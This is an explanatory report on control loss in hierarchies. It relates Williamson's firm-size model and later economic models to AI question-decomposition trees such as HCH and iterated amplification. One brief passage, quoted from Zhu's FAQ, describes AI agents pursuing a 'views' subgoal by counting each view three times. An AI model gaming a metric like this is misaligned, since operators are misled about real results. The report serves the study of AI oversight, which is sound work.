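# Control Loss in Hierarchies and the Depth of Question-Answering Trees

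## Trees of questions and the idea of control loss

Control loss is the gap between what the head of a hierarchy intends and what the people at the bottom do. The idea comes from the economics of the firm. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Oliver Williamson (1967) built a model in which each layer of a company carries out only a fraction of what the layer above intended, and the fractions multiply on the way down. He used it to explain why firms do not grow without limit.

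Since about 2016, AI safety researchers have discussed question-answering systems structured much like a firm. A person or AI system takes a question that is too hard to answer directly, splits it into easier questions and hands these to assistants, who may split them again. The researchers hope that a great many modest contributions can add up to an answer that no single contributor could have produced. Some of these discussions consider trees with a hundred layers of delegation, far more than any company has. It therefore seems natural to ask what Williamson's model, and the work that followed it, would predict about how much of what the person at the top wanted to know reaches the bottom of such a tree, and whether the answer that comes back still fits it.

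### How a decomposition tree works

In a decomposition tree, an answerer splits a question into subquestions, and other answerers split those in turn. The answers then go back up the tree, and each answerer combines the answers to its own subquestions. A node is one answerer with one question. The root is the node with the original question, and a leaf is a node that answers its question without splitting it.

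Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe someone comparing two designs for a public transit system. A simplified version of their example forms a tree with six nodes. At the root, someone asks which design is better, A or B, and gives three assistants one subquestion each: which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. The assistants with the usefulness and risk questions answer directly, so they are leaves. The assistant with the cost question asks one helper for the construction costs and another for the yearly maintenance cost.

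The answers then pass up the tree (the figures are invented). The construction leaf returns 900 million for A and 600 million for B. The maintenance leaf returns 20 million a year for A and 40 million for B. Combining these requires choosing a period. The cost node uses ten years, which gives 1,100 million for A and 1,000 million for B, and it returns the answer that B is cheaper. The root also receives the answers that the designs are about equally useful and that neither carries serious risk, so it selects B.

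But suppose the root question was meant to cover thirty years, because that is how long the city will keep the system. Over that period A costs 1,500 million and B costs 1,800 million, so A is the better choice. Both leaves were right and so was the cost node's arithmetic, but the cost node answered a slightly different question from the one intended, and the answer "B is cheaper" doesn't show this. In the longer version by Christiano and colleagues, the trade-off between immediate and distant costs is a separate subquestion, and they point out that combining subanswers takes value judgments as well as facts.

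A wrong answer can also come from a simple mistake rather than a misunderstanding. If the construction leaf had misread a budget and reported 500 million for A, the root would have received a wrong answer about cost. Mistakes and misunderstandings have different remedies.

The non-profit research group Ought has published a short program that runs such trees with a language model. In Ought's *Recursive amplification*, the user sets the depth of the tree. At depth 0, the model answers the question directly (the worked example is "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?"). At depth 1, it first writes subquestions and answers each of them, then uses these questions and answers as background when it answers the original. At depth 2, it does the same for every subquestion. In this basic version, the model answers each subquestion without being given the question it is meant to help answer,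 so a copy of the model that has to "compare the total cost" would be in the same position as the cost node above. The first exercise for the reader is to fix this by passing down the questions from further up the tree as context.

### HCH and iterated amplification

The idealised form of such a tree is HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In the post *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016), Paul Christiano imagines a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on, which makes every node in the tree the same person.

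Commenters on the post noted that it isn't obvious this process ever stops. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the copies form an endless chain in which nobody does any work. The process ends if Hugh answers whatever he can and asks only smaller questions when he can't. One commenter gave the example of a mathematical conjecture that Hugh can't prove on his own but could prove given lemmas A, B and C. The copy who receives A would need lemmas Aa, Ab and Ac to prove it. The copy who receives Aa sees how to prove it and sends the proof back up.

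Another commenter asked what a finite tree could achieve with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day of thinking each. Christiano guessed that this was "in the ballpark" of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass each other pointers (references to large objects that nobody has to write out in full). He added that most people are not so optimistic. The commenter wasn't sure either, since one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

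The name HCH has been used for two structures. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, calls the strict tree, where questions go down and answers come up, "weak HCH". In "strong HCH" the people can also write to each other directly and share an external memory, and by 2018 Christiano used HCH to mean this version. Williamson's picture fits the weak version better, because in the strong one a node that was unsure about the period could perhaps look up what the root had in mind. Here HCH means the strict tree unless the text says otherwise.

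Iterated amplification is a method for training a model to imitate HCH, which nobody can run. A person answers questions with help from several copies of a model, the model learns to predict the resulting answers, and copies of the improved model become the helpers in the next round. The untrained model is useless as a helper, so the model first learns what the person can do alone. It then learns what the person can do with helpers of that standard. Each successful round adds roughly one layer of depth to the tree.

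Christiano and colleagues describe the end product as an approximation to "an exponentially large team of copies of H", where H is the human expert. The team never actually exists. Each round uses a single split, training discards the tree, and the finished model may solve the problem in an entirely different way. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, adds that the method reaches HCH only in the limit of a perfect predictor, with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Short of that limit, a round can lose accuracy in two places, only the second of which also affects a tree of people. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments on algorithmic puzzles, the model was always less accurate than the team it was imitating. The team, in turn, was slightly less accurate on questions of one depth than the model was on questions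 one layer shallower, because it needed several correct answers from the model to get one of its own right.

### Depth, span and the size of a tree

The depth of a tree, d, is the number of handoffs from root to leaf. In the transit example it is 2 along the longest branch. Williamson counts levels instead, n = d + 1, so a tree with 10 levels has a depth of 9. The span, s, is the number of subquestions directly under one node, or in a firm the number of subordinates directly under one manager.

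Two further quantities describe how well a tree works. Fidelity, α, is the fraction of a superior's intention that a subordinate carries out, and it lies between 0 and 1. The cost node that settled on ten years had a fidelity below 1. Node error, ε, is the probability that a node gives a wrong answer when everything it received was right, as with the misread budget. The two can be hard to separate, because a bad answer that reaches the root often doesn't show whether someone made a mistake or misunderstood the question.

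How much damage a single error does depends on the combination rule, which determines how a parent's answer depends on its children's answers. The rule may require all of the children's answers to be right, require only a majority to be right, or use only their average. A five per cent error in the maintenance bill would probably not change the choice between A and B, but a leaf answer that missed a fatal flaw in one of the tunnels could.

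In a full tree, every node above the leaves asks s subquestions and every leaf sits at depth d. The number of nodes is then 1 + s + s² + … + s^d, which for s greater than 1 comes to

(s^(d+1) − 1)/(s − 1).

With a span of 5 the numbers are:

| Depth d | Leaves | All nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 25 | 31 |
| 3 | 125 | 156 |
| 4 | 625 | 781 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 19,531 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 12,207,031 |

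This growth is the reason to want depth. With a span of 5, ten handoffs put about twelve million answerers to work on one question. The tree that the commenter proposed to Christiano, with ten levels and ten queries each, has 1,111,111,111 nodes, which would take about three million years of thought at a day per node. In a tree with span 5 and any depth above zero, at least four fifths of the nodes are leaves, so most of the answering happens at the level farthest from the root.

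A tree with a wider span reaches the same size with fewer handoffs. Ought's *Factored Cognition* opens with a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 100 assistants. This tree passes a million nodes after three handoffs, while a tree with a span of 5 needs nine. But the person at each node has a hundred answers to read and combine in 15 minutes.

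### The worry, and two possible ways out

A deep tree may lose most of the intention set at the root even if each handoff loses only a little. If the fidelity α is 0.9 at every handoff, then after d = 10 handoffs the leaves carry out 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, of that intention. The control loss, 1 − α^d, is about 65 per cent.

People close to Christiano's programme saw the problem early. Zhu asks in an FAQ whether, if a well-meaning assistant delegates to another well-meaning assistant, and so on for a hundred layers, the last one won't hold an "extremely distorted version" of what the first person cared about. The FAQ also gives an example with only one handoff, in which nobody means any harm. An operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue, one group of agents proposes more views as a subgoal, and a second group pursues views very competently by counting each of them three times.

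Zhu, answering on Christiano's behalf, says that we should expect this distortion by default. The plan is therefore to train assistants that are extremely cautious about whether they are being helpful and that go back to the overseer whenever they are unsure. That would help when an assistant has doubts, but it is less clear that it would have helped the cost node, which had no doubts about ten years.

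Making every node a copy of one person could remove the control loss that comes from people wanting different things, which causes much of what goes wrong in a firm. The assistants in Ought's thought experiment are "just as capable and motivated as you are", and Christiano and colleagues argue that a team of copies has no incentives, politics or conflicting preferences to manage. If all control loss came from such conflicts, α would be 1 in HCH and depth would cause no loss. However, a copy shares the root's values but doesn't know what the root has just read. Ought describes this style of work, which it calls factored cognition, as built from "mostly context-free contributions" by agents who don't know the big picture. If the root learned about the thirty years from a briefing that it didn't pass on, a perfect copy at the cost node would still have to guess. People still disagree about whether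 a tree of copies avoids the problems of a bureaucracy.

The other approach is to accept the loss and repair it. With redundancy, several nodes receive the same question and the parent compares their answers. With checking, one node judges another's answer and accepts it or sends it back. Christiano calls one version of this reliability amplification, which combines several runs of an agent that is right, say, 80 per cent of the time into one that fails less often. Repair works best when the nodes fail on different questions. That condition is harder to meet under the first approach, because the more exactly the nodes are copies of one person, the more likely they are to share a blind spot. If three copies all assume ten years, comparing their answers will not expose the assumption.

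### What different kinds of evidence could settle

Economic models, Williamson's and the later ones, can show what follows from an assumed fidelity, span and reason for the loss. They cannot determine α for a tree of copies, and the reasons they usually assume, such as employees with interests of their own, may not apply there. The mathematics of error in trees can give thresholds, such as how small ε must be before checking outpaces the accumulation of mistakes, but someone still has to measure whether real nodes fall below them. The conceptual argument over copies can establish that some cause of loss remains when everyone is the same person, but not how much loss it produces.

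Researchers have measured losses at handoffs between people in chains of retelling, in relay experiments where strangers pick up one another's work, and in firms. But no one has staffed a hierarchy with copies of a single person, so these measurements combine any loss from the handoff itself with the loss from differences between people.

Language models remove that obstacle. A researcher can run the same model at every node and change the depth by changing one number, as in Ought's program, which makes this the most direct test of the question. EleutherAI, a group of researchers, did an early version with GPT-3, using decomposition on arithmetic problems that the model could not otherwise solve. Such tasks are suitable because they have a known right answer and a known way of splitting, but this also limits what the experiments can show. Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written algorithm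 to split their tasks, and they say that their results provide no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. An arithmetic problem also leaves very little room for a node to misinterpret the intent of the root question. An experiment of this kind can therefore measure ε quite well but provides very little information about α, the quantity that Williamson's model is about.

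## Williamson's 1967 model of control loss

The economist Martin Beckmann argued in 1960 that managers' pay doesn't stop a firm from growing, even though a larger firm needs more managers, and then managers for those managers. According to the summary of his result in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* (Goubko and Mishin, 2008), the cost of management rises roughly in proportion to the size of the firm, provided that every manager has some minimum number of subordinates and that pay doesn't climb too steeply from one level to the next. A firm that makes money with a hundred workers would then make about a hundred times as much with ten thousand.

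Williamson looked for the limit in communication instead. He drew on a lecture by the economist Kenneth Boulding, who had said that the leaders of large and authoritarian organisations are likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds". Williamson's model uses this idea to calculate how many levels a firm should have.

### How a firm loses control

Williamson defined control as "the fraction α of the intentions of a superior effectively satisfied by a subordinate", which this report calls fidelity. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) quote his reasoning at length in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. He argued that an extra level reduces the top executive's control partly because facts going up and instructions going down must pass through one more person, and people garble what they pass on. His evidence for this garbling was the psychologist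 Frederic Bartlett's experiments with chains of people retelling a story.

The other part of the loss comes from limited attention. An executive who was already fully occupied before the firm expanded can learn about its new parts only by learning less about the old ones. The executive's instructions to each part become less detailed for the same reason. So α covers two different things, distortion and limited attention, and both would remain even if everyone in the firm wanted the same outcome.

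The losses then multiply, so if α is the same at every handoff, a firm with n levels has a cumulative control of

A = α^(n−1)

where n − 1 is the number of handoffs.

Williamson presented this as the mechanism behind the "Law of Diminishing Control", which the political economist Anthony Downs had just proposed in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), a general theory of how government bureaus make decisions. The law holds that the larger an organisation becomes, the less control the people at the top have over its actions, but it does not specify how quickly control falls. In Williamson's model, α and the span s determine the rate. A firm with N workers at the bottom has log N/log s handoffs, so control falls as a small negative power of N. With a span of 5 and α = 0.9, a firm has to grow fivefold to lose a tenth of its remaining control, and doubling in size reduces control by about 4 per cent.

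### From control to profit

To get from control to the size of a firm, Williamson needed to know what the firm earns and what it pays. Only the people on the bottom level produce anything. With a span of s there are s^(n−1) of them, and each would produce one unit of output if control were perfect. Since control is only α^(n−1), total output is

Q = (αs)^(n−1).

α was defined in terms of intentions but is used in the formula as a fraction of output. If workers carry out 60 per cent of what those at the top intended, the firm gets 60 per cent of the product. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, likewise describes it as a proportional loss of productivity at each level. This is reasonable for a worker who spends two hours in every five on something useless, but less reasonable for an intention that is worth nothing until somebody has carried out all of it.

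Wages rise by a factor β from each level to the one above. If a production worker earns w0, the worker's supervisor earns βw0, the next manager up earns β²w0, and so on. Level i, counted from the top, has s^(i−1) people who each earn w0β^(n−i). The sum over all levels is

w0(s^n − β^n)/(s − β).

When s is much larger than β, the term β^n hardly matters, and dropping it leaves w0·s^n/(s − β). For example, with a span of 5, β = 1.5 and seven levels, β^n is about 17 and s^n is 78,125.

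If the firm sells each unit at a price P and spends r on materials for it, its net revenue is

P(αs)^(n−1) − w0·s^n/(s − β) − r(αs)^(n−1).

Beckmann's result reappears if α = 1. The wage bill per production worker is then w0·s/(s − β), which does not depend on n. With s = 5 and β = 1.5 it is about 1.43w0, so managers' pay adds about 43 per cent to the wages of production workers. With perfect control, output per worker doesn't depend on n either, so a firm that earns a profit on each worker should keep adding levels indefinitely. When α is below 1, the cost per worker stays the same but output per worker falls as the firm adds levels.

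### The best number of levels

The firm chooses n to make net revenue as large as possible. Treating n as a continuous quantity and setting the derivative to zero gives

(P − r)(αs)^(n−1)·ln(αs) = w0·s^n·ln s/(s − β).

Dividing both sides by (P − r)·s^(n−1)·ln(αs) leaves cumulative control alone on the left:

α^(n−1) = [w0/(P − r)] · [s/(s − β)] · [ln s/ln(αs)].

Taking logarithms then gives the solution that Mookherjee prints, with the cost of materials already subtracted from his price:

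n* = 1 + (1/ln α)·[ln(w0/(P − r)) + ln(s/(s − β)) + ln(ln s/ln(αs))].

At this point the second derivative of net revenue equals (P − r)(αs)^(n−1)·ln(αs)·ln α. It is negative when α is below 1 and αs is above 1, so the point is a maximum.

Suppose s = 5, β = 1.5 and w0/(P − r) = 1/3, so that a perfectly controlled worker produces three times his wage, net of materials costs. The formula then gives the values below, where the last three columns are for the best whole number of levels.

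| α | n* | Best whole number | Production workers | Control at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.7 | 4 | 125 | 51% |
| 0.90 | 7.4 | 7 | 15,625 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 14.8 | 15 | 6.1 billion | 49% |

Halving the loss at each handoff roughly doubles the best number of levels, and each added level multiplies the workforce by five, so the best firm size grows enormously. At α = 0.95 it is about 7.6 billion people, close to the world's population. With these numbers, the model can explain why some limit exists, but it could predict the size of an actual firm only if somebody had measured α to within a percentage point or two. Mookherjee points out that the model takes both α and β as given and doesn't explain where the control loss comes from.

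The last column shows that, whatever α is, the firm adds levels until only about half of the top's intention reaches the bottom. Each production worker costs 1.43 times the worker's wage, including managers' pay, and would bring in 3 times that wage under perfect control, so the firm breaks even when control has fallen to 1.43/3, or 48 per cent. The best size is about two thirds of a level short of that point. A higher α therefore lets the firm add more levels but leaves control at the bottom about the same.

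A firm should accept more control loss when the part of the intention that survives is worth more. If a perfectly controlled worker produced ten times his wage instead of three, the best number of levels at α = 0.9 would rise from 7.4 to 18.8, and only 15 per cent of the intention would reach the bottom. But a firm can lose heavily by growing slightly past its best size. At α = 0.8, a firm with four levels earns a net revenue of about 13 times a production worker's wage, while a firm with five loses about 125 times that wage.

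The model requires αs to be greater than 1. An extra level multiplies the number of production workers by s and the useful output of each by α, so it multiplies total output by αs. If αs is 1 or less, an extra level raises the wage bill without raising output, and the equation for the best n has no solution. With a span of 5, α must exceed 0.2.

That condition is necessary but far from sufficient. In the same example, someone working alone produces output worth 3 wages and is paid 1, which leaves a surplus of 2. A boss with five workers is paid 1.5 wages and the workers are paid 5 in total, while their output is worth 15α. Together they produce a larger surplus than the lone worker only if 15α − 6.5 is more than 2, so α has to be above about 0.57. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn make the general point that when α falls far enough, the best number of levels is one and the firm has no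 reason to exist.

### What the model takes for granted

The formula uses a single α for every level and every kind of instruction. *Transmission Control through Organizational Hierarchy*, a questionnaire study of 215 departments, gives some reason to doubt that one value fits all of them. Control over results passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while control over how people behaved at work showed almost no consistency between levels.

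The 2015 article by van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describes an extreme case that one of them came across in Sierra Leone in the 1980s. A United Nations soil survey had foreign experts but no vehicles, because the local government had not provided any. Two or three years later the experts were still there, unable to do any work of value. The UN kept strict control of spending, and he believes that the planning and budget were probably in order, but nobody at the top knew that there was no output. This is one man's recollection, and both men say that such cases prove nothing. Still, it is hard to give the project a single α, since the value would be close to 1 for control of spending and close to 0 for the survey work.

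Williamson also assumed that superiors are normally more competent than their subordinates. Without this assumption, departing from orders might improve output, so losing control would not necessarily reduce it. He further assumed that the firm had already exhausted the gains from specialisation, so growth brings no new efficiencies to offset the loss of control.

The basic model fixes the span, which makes wide spans look better than they are. A firm with a hundred workers needs three levels if each manager has ten subordinates and four if each has five. At α = 0.9, the firm with a span of 10 keeps 81 per cent of the intention and the firm with a span of 5 keeps 73 per cent. But a manager with five subordinates has more time for each of them, and if that raises α above about 0.93, the taller firm has better control. Williamson accounted for this in an extended version where α = exp(−ks²)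 and s is the span. A value of k that gives α = 0.9 at a span of 5 gives only 0.66 at a span of 10. Larger firms then have more levels and narrower spans, although Mookherjee suspects this depends on the formula.

Each worker in the model receives instructions through a single chain of managers and cannot check them against a second source. The firm's output is the sum of what the workers produce. Goubko and Mishin object that a sum ignores how much workers depend on one another, which many economists regard as the main reason firms exist. Their own model takes the opposite extreme, in which the least productive worker sets the output of the whole firm. Under that rule, one chain that badly garbled its instructions would reduce output far more than it does in Williamson's model.

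Finally, the model is static. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn added time by simulating one boss and one worker, both honest and trying to help. The boss gives orders and asks for information, the worker answers, and the boss uses the slightly garbled answer to frame the next orders and request. In eight of ten runs of a hundred periods, control held for a while and then collapsed suddenly and permanently. In the other two, it collapsed when they ran the simulation longer. They conclude that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable.

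That conclusion depends heavily on how the simulation relates the quality of the worker's answer to the quality of the boss's request. In an earlier version, the two were proportional, and control fluctuated but never collapsed. The researchers thought this unrealistic and raised the request quality to the power 1.2, citing experiments in which people distorted a message more when it made less sense to them. A request of quality 0.5 then gets an answer of quality 0.44 before any further garbling. Some effect of this kind is plausible, but the researchers chose the exponent rather than measuring it.

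### Do errors add or multiply?

In 1980 the economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued that errors grow linearly with the length of the chain of command instead of compounding, and they built a model in which a firm can grow without limit and lose no efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn call the linear claim illogical. If each handoff preserves a constant percentage of what it receives, that percentage can apply only to the part that is still correct, because an instruction that is already garbled can't be lost again.

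This reply is right for messages made up of separate items. Suppose the root in the transit example tells its assistants to compare costs over thirty years. At each handoff, the thirty-year period is either passed on or dropped. If it has a 95 per cent chance of being passed on each time, it has a 60 per cent chance of lasting through ten handoffs and a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting through a hundred.

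A cost estimate behaves differently. Suppose that each person who passes it on adds an independent error, as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation of 10 million. The variances of independent errors add, so the variance after d handoffs is d times the variance after one, the linear growth that Marris and Mueller had in mind. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of d, so after a hundred handoffs it is 100 million, on a figure of perhaps 900 million. The estimate may still be useful at that point, although even the first handoff almost always changes it.

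Both sides describe something real, but whether losses add or compound cannot explain why they disagree about the size of firms. The difference barely matters for short chains. At 5 per cent a handoff, the loss after three handoffs is 14.3 per cent if it compounds and 15 per cent if it adds. Over longer chains, the gap grows. Compounding losses reach 40 per cent after ten handoffs and 64 per cent after twenty, while additive losses reach 50 and 100 per cent. If each handoff in the worked example took away ten percentage points of the original intention, instead of a tenth of what was left, the best number of levels would fall from 7.4 to 5.6, making the firm smaller.

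The limitless firm comes from another part of the argument. Marris and Mueller write X_L for the message that level L receives from level L + 1 above it, and they relate the error to the message by a regression equation:

X_L − X_(L+1) = (b − 1)·X_(L+1) + μ_L.

Here μ_L is random noise. Moving X_(L+1) to the right-hand side gives X_L = b·X_(L+1) + μ_L, so each level passes on b times what it received, plus noise. If b = 1, the noise accumulates, as in the cost estimate. If b is greater than 1, each level exaggerates. If ten managers in a chain each pad an estimate by 5 per cent, they inflate it by 63 per cent in total. This fits the economist Gordon Tullock's description, quoted in Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, of "whispering down the lane", in which error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain.

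Marris and Mueller suggested that effective monitoring could bring b below 1. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the whole result, arguing that a value of b below 1 would require a copy to be more faithful than its original, which no monitoring can achieve.

The equation doesn't quite imply that. If X is the message, a b below 1 means that the message shrinks at every level, and a fraction b^d remains after d handoffs. This is Williamson's formula with b in place of α, so the limit still applies. The optimistic conclusion seems to require X to be the accumulated departure from what the top wanted. A b below 1 then means that each level corrects part of the error it inherits, so the total error levels off.

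The two camps differ, then, over whether anyone can repair an instruction that has already gone wrong. Williamson assumed that nobody does, and a little repair is enough to overturn his result. If each handoff garbles 10 per cent of what is still correct but also restores 10 per cent of what earlier handoffs garbled, control falls towards 50 per cent but never below it, however long the chain becomes. The firm in the worked example breaks even at 48 per cent, so it could add levels without limit.

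But the repair requires information from outside the chain. The 2015 reply is correct that a worker who hears "ten years" from a manager who also believes it can't recover the original thirty from that message alone. The worker could recover it from another source, such as the city's published plan. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn recommend multiple sources and cross-checks, and they report that the Dutch branch of Unilever cultivated its works councils partly as a second channel of information between management and staff. In their view, such channels raise α but never to 1, which would postpone the limit without removing it. But if a second channel also restores a steady share of what the chain has already lost, the limit may disappear even if α stays below 1.

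## Later economic models of supervision, span and depth

In Williamson's formula, α^(n−1), a firm chooses its number of levels, n, but has little control over α, the share of an instruction that survives each handoff. Later economists asked why subordinates fall short and what a firm could do about it. A subordinate may want something different from the boss, receive a garbled instruction, have a boss with too little time, or not know how to do the job. Williamson's α combined garbled instructions with bosses' limited time. The cause matters because a firm can reduce some losses much more cheaply near the top of the hierarchy than near the bottom, and there may be no limit to the size of a firm that can do this.

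### Supervision and effort

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, treated α as a measure of effort. Employees in their model slack off unless somebody checks on them. In Goubko and Mishin's summary, α is roughly the share of the day that a worker spends producing or a manager spends monitoring, and the firm chooses the number of workers, the number of levels, and the span and wage at each level. Calvo and Wellisz found that the height of the hierarchy doesn't limit the size of the firm if employees can't tell when a supervisor is monitoring them, but that loss of control may limit it if they can.

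A simplified example shows why this detail matters. Suppose a supervisor has five subordinates and can watch only one at a time. If they can see her coming, each works only while being watched, a fifth of the time. Her boss also has five subordinates, and she works only while he watches her. Her subordinates then work a twenty-fifth of the time, and 25 workers produce as much as one who works all the time. In Williamson's terms, αs is exactly 1, so another level adds wages but no output.

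Now suppose that nobody can see where the supervisor is looking. Each subordinate knows only that there is a one-in-five chance that she is watching him at any moment. If an hour of slacking is worth $2 to a worker, any penalty above $10 for being caught makes slacking not worthwhile at any hour. The same applies to the supervisor, whose boss watches her in the same way. Everyone works all the time, α is close to 1 at every level, and the firm can keep growing, as in Beckmann's model.

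The example assumes that the firm can impose the penalty. With a span of 50, the penalty would have to exceed $100, which might be more than the job is worth to the worker. Camacho and White (1981), in *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, disputed the original result. According to van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, the note refuted that result mathematically, and only "brave additional assumptions" can rescue it. The 2015 article doesn't explain which step fails, and Goubko and Mishin cite the result without mentioning the objection. It seems safest to treat the contrast between visible and invisible supervision as sound and the claim of unlimited growth as disputed.

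Calvo and Wellisz also gave a reason for paying essentially identical employees different wages at different levels. In the example, a supervisor who stops watching lets five other people slack off too, so her effort is worth more to the firm than theirs, even if she is no more talented.

Unannounced checks are less useful when subordinates withhold what they know. A boss may see that someone is working hard without learning how hard the job was. McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational diseconomies of scale*, studied firms in which people have private information of this kind. In their model, the resulting inefficiency varies with the length of the hierarchy, and the costs of operating the hierarchy limit the size of the firm. Conclusions about depth therefore differ even among models that attribute control loss to subordinates' motives.

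### The time it takes to coordinate

Keren and Levhari (1983), in *The Internal Organization of the Firm and the Shape of Average Costs*, set motives aside and modelled a firm whose output falls as its managers take longer to coordinate. Their earlier paper, *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* (1979), studied the best shape for such a hierarchy when the firm minimises the sum of its wage costs and the costs of delayed decisions.

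The trade-off is easy to see if a manager spends one unit of time on each subordinate and each level has to finish before the next can start. With a span of s and d handoffs, the delay is sd. A firm with N workers needs ln N/ln s handoffs, so the delay is

(s/ln s)·ln N.

This is smallest when ln s = 1, which means a span of e, or about 2.72. For a firm with 4,096 workers, the possibilities include:

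| Span | Handoffs | Delay | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 4,095 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 1,365 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 585 |
| 16 | 3 | 48 | 273 |
| 64 | 2 | 128 | 65 |

The hierarchy with the fewest levels is by far the slowest, because each manager has a queue of 64 people. But the faster hierarchies need many more managers, so a firm that also cares about wages will choose a span wider than e. Most managers are on the lowest managerial level, so widening spans there saves the most money. This fits the 1979 result that spans should increase down the hierarchy and be equal only if wages don't matter.

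Whether delay limits the size of the firm depends on how quickly a late decision loses value. If every unit of delay destroys a fixed fraction of the remaining value, each handoff preserves exp(−ks) of the value, where s is the span and k is a constant. This is Williamson's model with a fidelity that falls as the span widens. If a late decision always keeps, say, 70 per cent of its value, the limit may disappear. Keren and Levhari concluded that firms have a limit "under reasonable, though not all, conditions".

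### Why losses near the top can be smaller

Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combined the models of Williamson, Calvo and Wellisz, and Keren and Levhari. In his model, the firm chooses effort, wages, span and the number of tiers together. Qian showed that effort and pay both fall from top to bottom in the best hierarchy. According to Goubko and Mishin, he also proved that the best span is always greater than e.

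Effort is highest at the top because each worker's output is the product of their own effort and the efforts of all the managers above them. In a firm with a span of 5 and six handoffs, a 1 per cent drop in the top manager's effort reduces the output of all 15,625 workers by 1 per cent, which is like losing 156 workers. The same drop by a manager at the lowest level affects five workers. The firm also has only one top manager to pay, so it can afford to buy a lot of effort there. The economist Sherwin Rosen had similarly argued in *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings* (1982) that talent at the top raises productivity throughout the firm, which can support enormous rewards for the people who have it.

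This undermines the assumption of a single α. Suppose the lowest handoff loses 10 per cent of what reaches it, the one above loses 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on up. After ten handoffs 81 per cent of the intention survives, compared with 35 per cent if every handoff loses 10 per cent. The figure stays at about 81 per cent however many levels the firm adds at the top. If every handoff preserves something, an endlessly long chain retains a positive share of the intention exactly when the fractions lost at its handoffs have a finite sum.

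Goubko and Mishin report that in Qian's model, profit keeps rising with firm size, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Control can still weaken as profit rises. Qian found that if a hierarchy expands without better technology, its workers exert less effort and earn less, while its top managers work harder and earn more. Growth is also less attractive than in Beckmann's model because, with these shrinking gains, two firms of half the size will usually earn more between them than one large firm.

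Goubko and Mishin's own model has a sharper dividing line. A manager's workload grows in proportion to the size of the units under his control raised to the power λ. It also grows as he tries to reduce losses, and eliminating them would take infinite effort. The manager's cost to the firm is the workload raised to the power ε (a cost parameter here, not node error). λ is low when work is standardised, because large units then mostly produce familiar problems, and ε is low when managers are capable.

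They combine these parameters into two numbers called α and β, which have nothing to do with Williamson's fidelity and wage ratio. If the value of the firm's product rises in proportion to its workforce, the product αβ decides whether it can grow indefinitely. When αβ is above 1, profit reaches a peak at some size and then falls. When it is below 1, there may be no limit. The formula is

αβ = ε(λ + δ)/(1 + εδ),

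where δ describes how quickly workload rises as the manager tries to lose less. Multiplying out shows that αβ is above 1 exactly when λε is above 1. At a given level of control, a manager's cost is proportional to unit size to the power λε. The firm therefore has a largest size if controlling a unit twice as large costs more than twice as much.

In their solution for managers' effort, the optimal loss at each handoff, measured as −ln ξ, where ξ is the fraction that survives, is proportional to unit size to the power αβ − 1. With a span of 5, units are five times as large one level up. If αβ = 0.3, the loss there is 5^(−0.7), or about a third, of the loss below. If the lowest handoff loses 10 per cent, at least 85 per cent of the intention reaches the bottom however tall the firm is. If αβ = 1.2, with the same span and the same loss at the lowest handoff, the loss grows by 38 per cent with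 each level up, and only about 0.1 per cent of the intention survives ten handoffs.

In Goubko and Mishin's model, a manager's pay is proportional to unit size raised to the power αβ. They report from empirical work on managers' pay that this exponent is between 0.2 and 0.4, so doubling the unit raises pay by 15 to 32 per cent. These values suggest that firms can grow without limit, but Goubko and Mishin consider both cases possible and say that better estimates of the parameters are needed to decide between them.

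The evidence is also weaker than it looks because, in this model, managers observe their subordinates' effort perfectly and report it without distortion. The firm compensates managers for their effort, so the remaining loss arises because attention is limited and the firm must pay for it. Pay data can't show how much a firm loses through garbled messages, and there is no obvious reason for garbling to fall to a third with each level up. A question-answering tree could copy the remedy by giving more time to nodes near the root, since there are few of them. That would reduce losses from haste, but perhaps not losses that occur because the root never passed on a briefing.

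### Speed, delay and mistakes

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated managers as processors with limited capacity. He judged a hierarchy by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to act on the information it receives. In his model nobody shirks or misunderstands, so the only loss comes from managers' limited capacity.

Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, explain how Radner's fastest hierarchy works. Suppose eight managers add up 40 cost estimates for the transit system, and each can process one figure per unit of time. Each manager adds five estimates, which takes five units. Four managers then pass their subtotals to the other four, who add them to their own. Two of those four pass their results to the other two, and one of the last two passes its result to the other. Each of these three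 rounds takes one unit, so the whole job takes eight units instead of the 40 that one person would need.

A more conventional hierarchy is slower. If one boss waits for subtotals from eight subordinates and then adds them up, the job takes 5 + 8 = 13 units. A regular tree of seven managers, in which each manager above the lowest level has two subordinates, takes 14. The managers at the top of these trees have nothing to do at first, whereas in Radner's design everyone starts with raw data.

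With N items and P managers, the delay in the fastest hierarchy is

N/P + log₂P.

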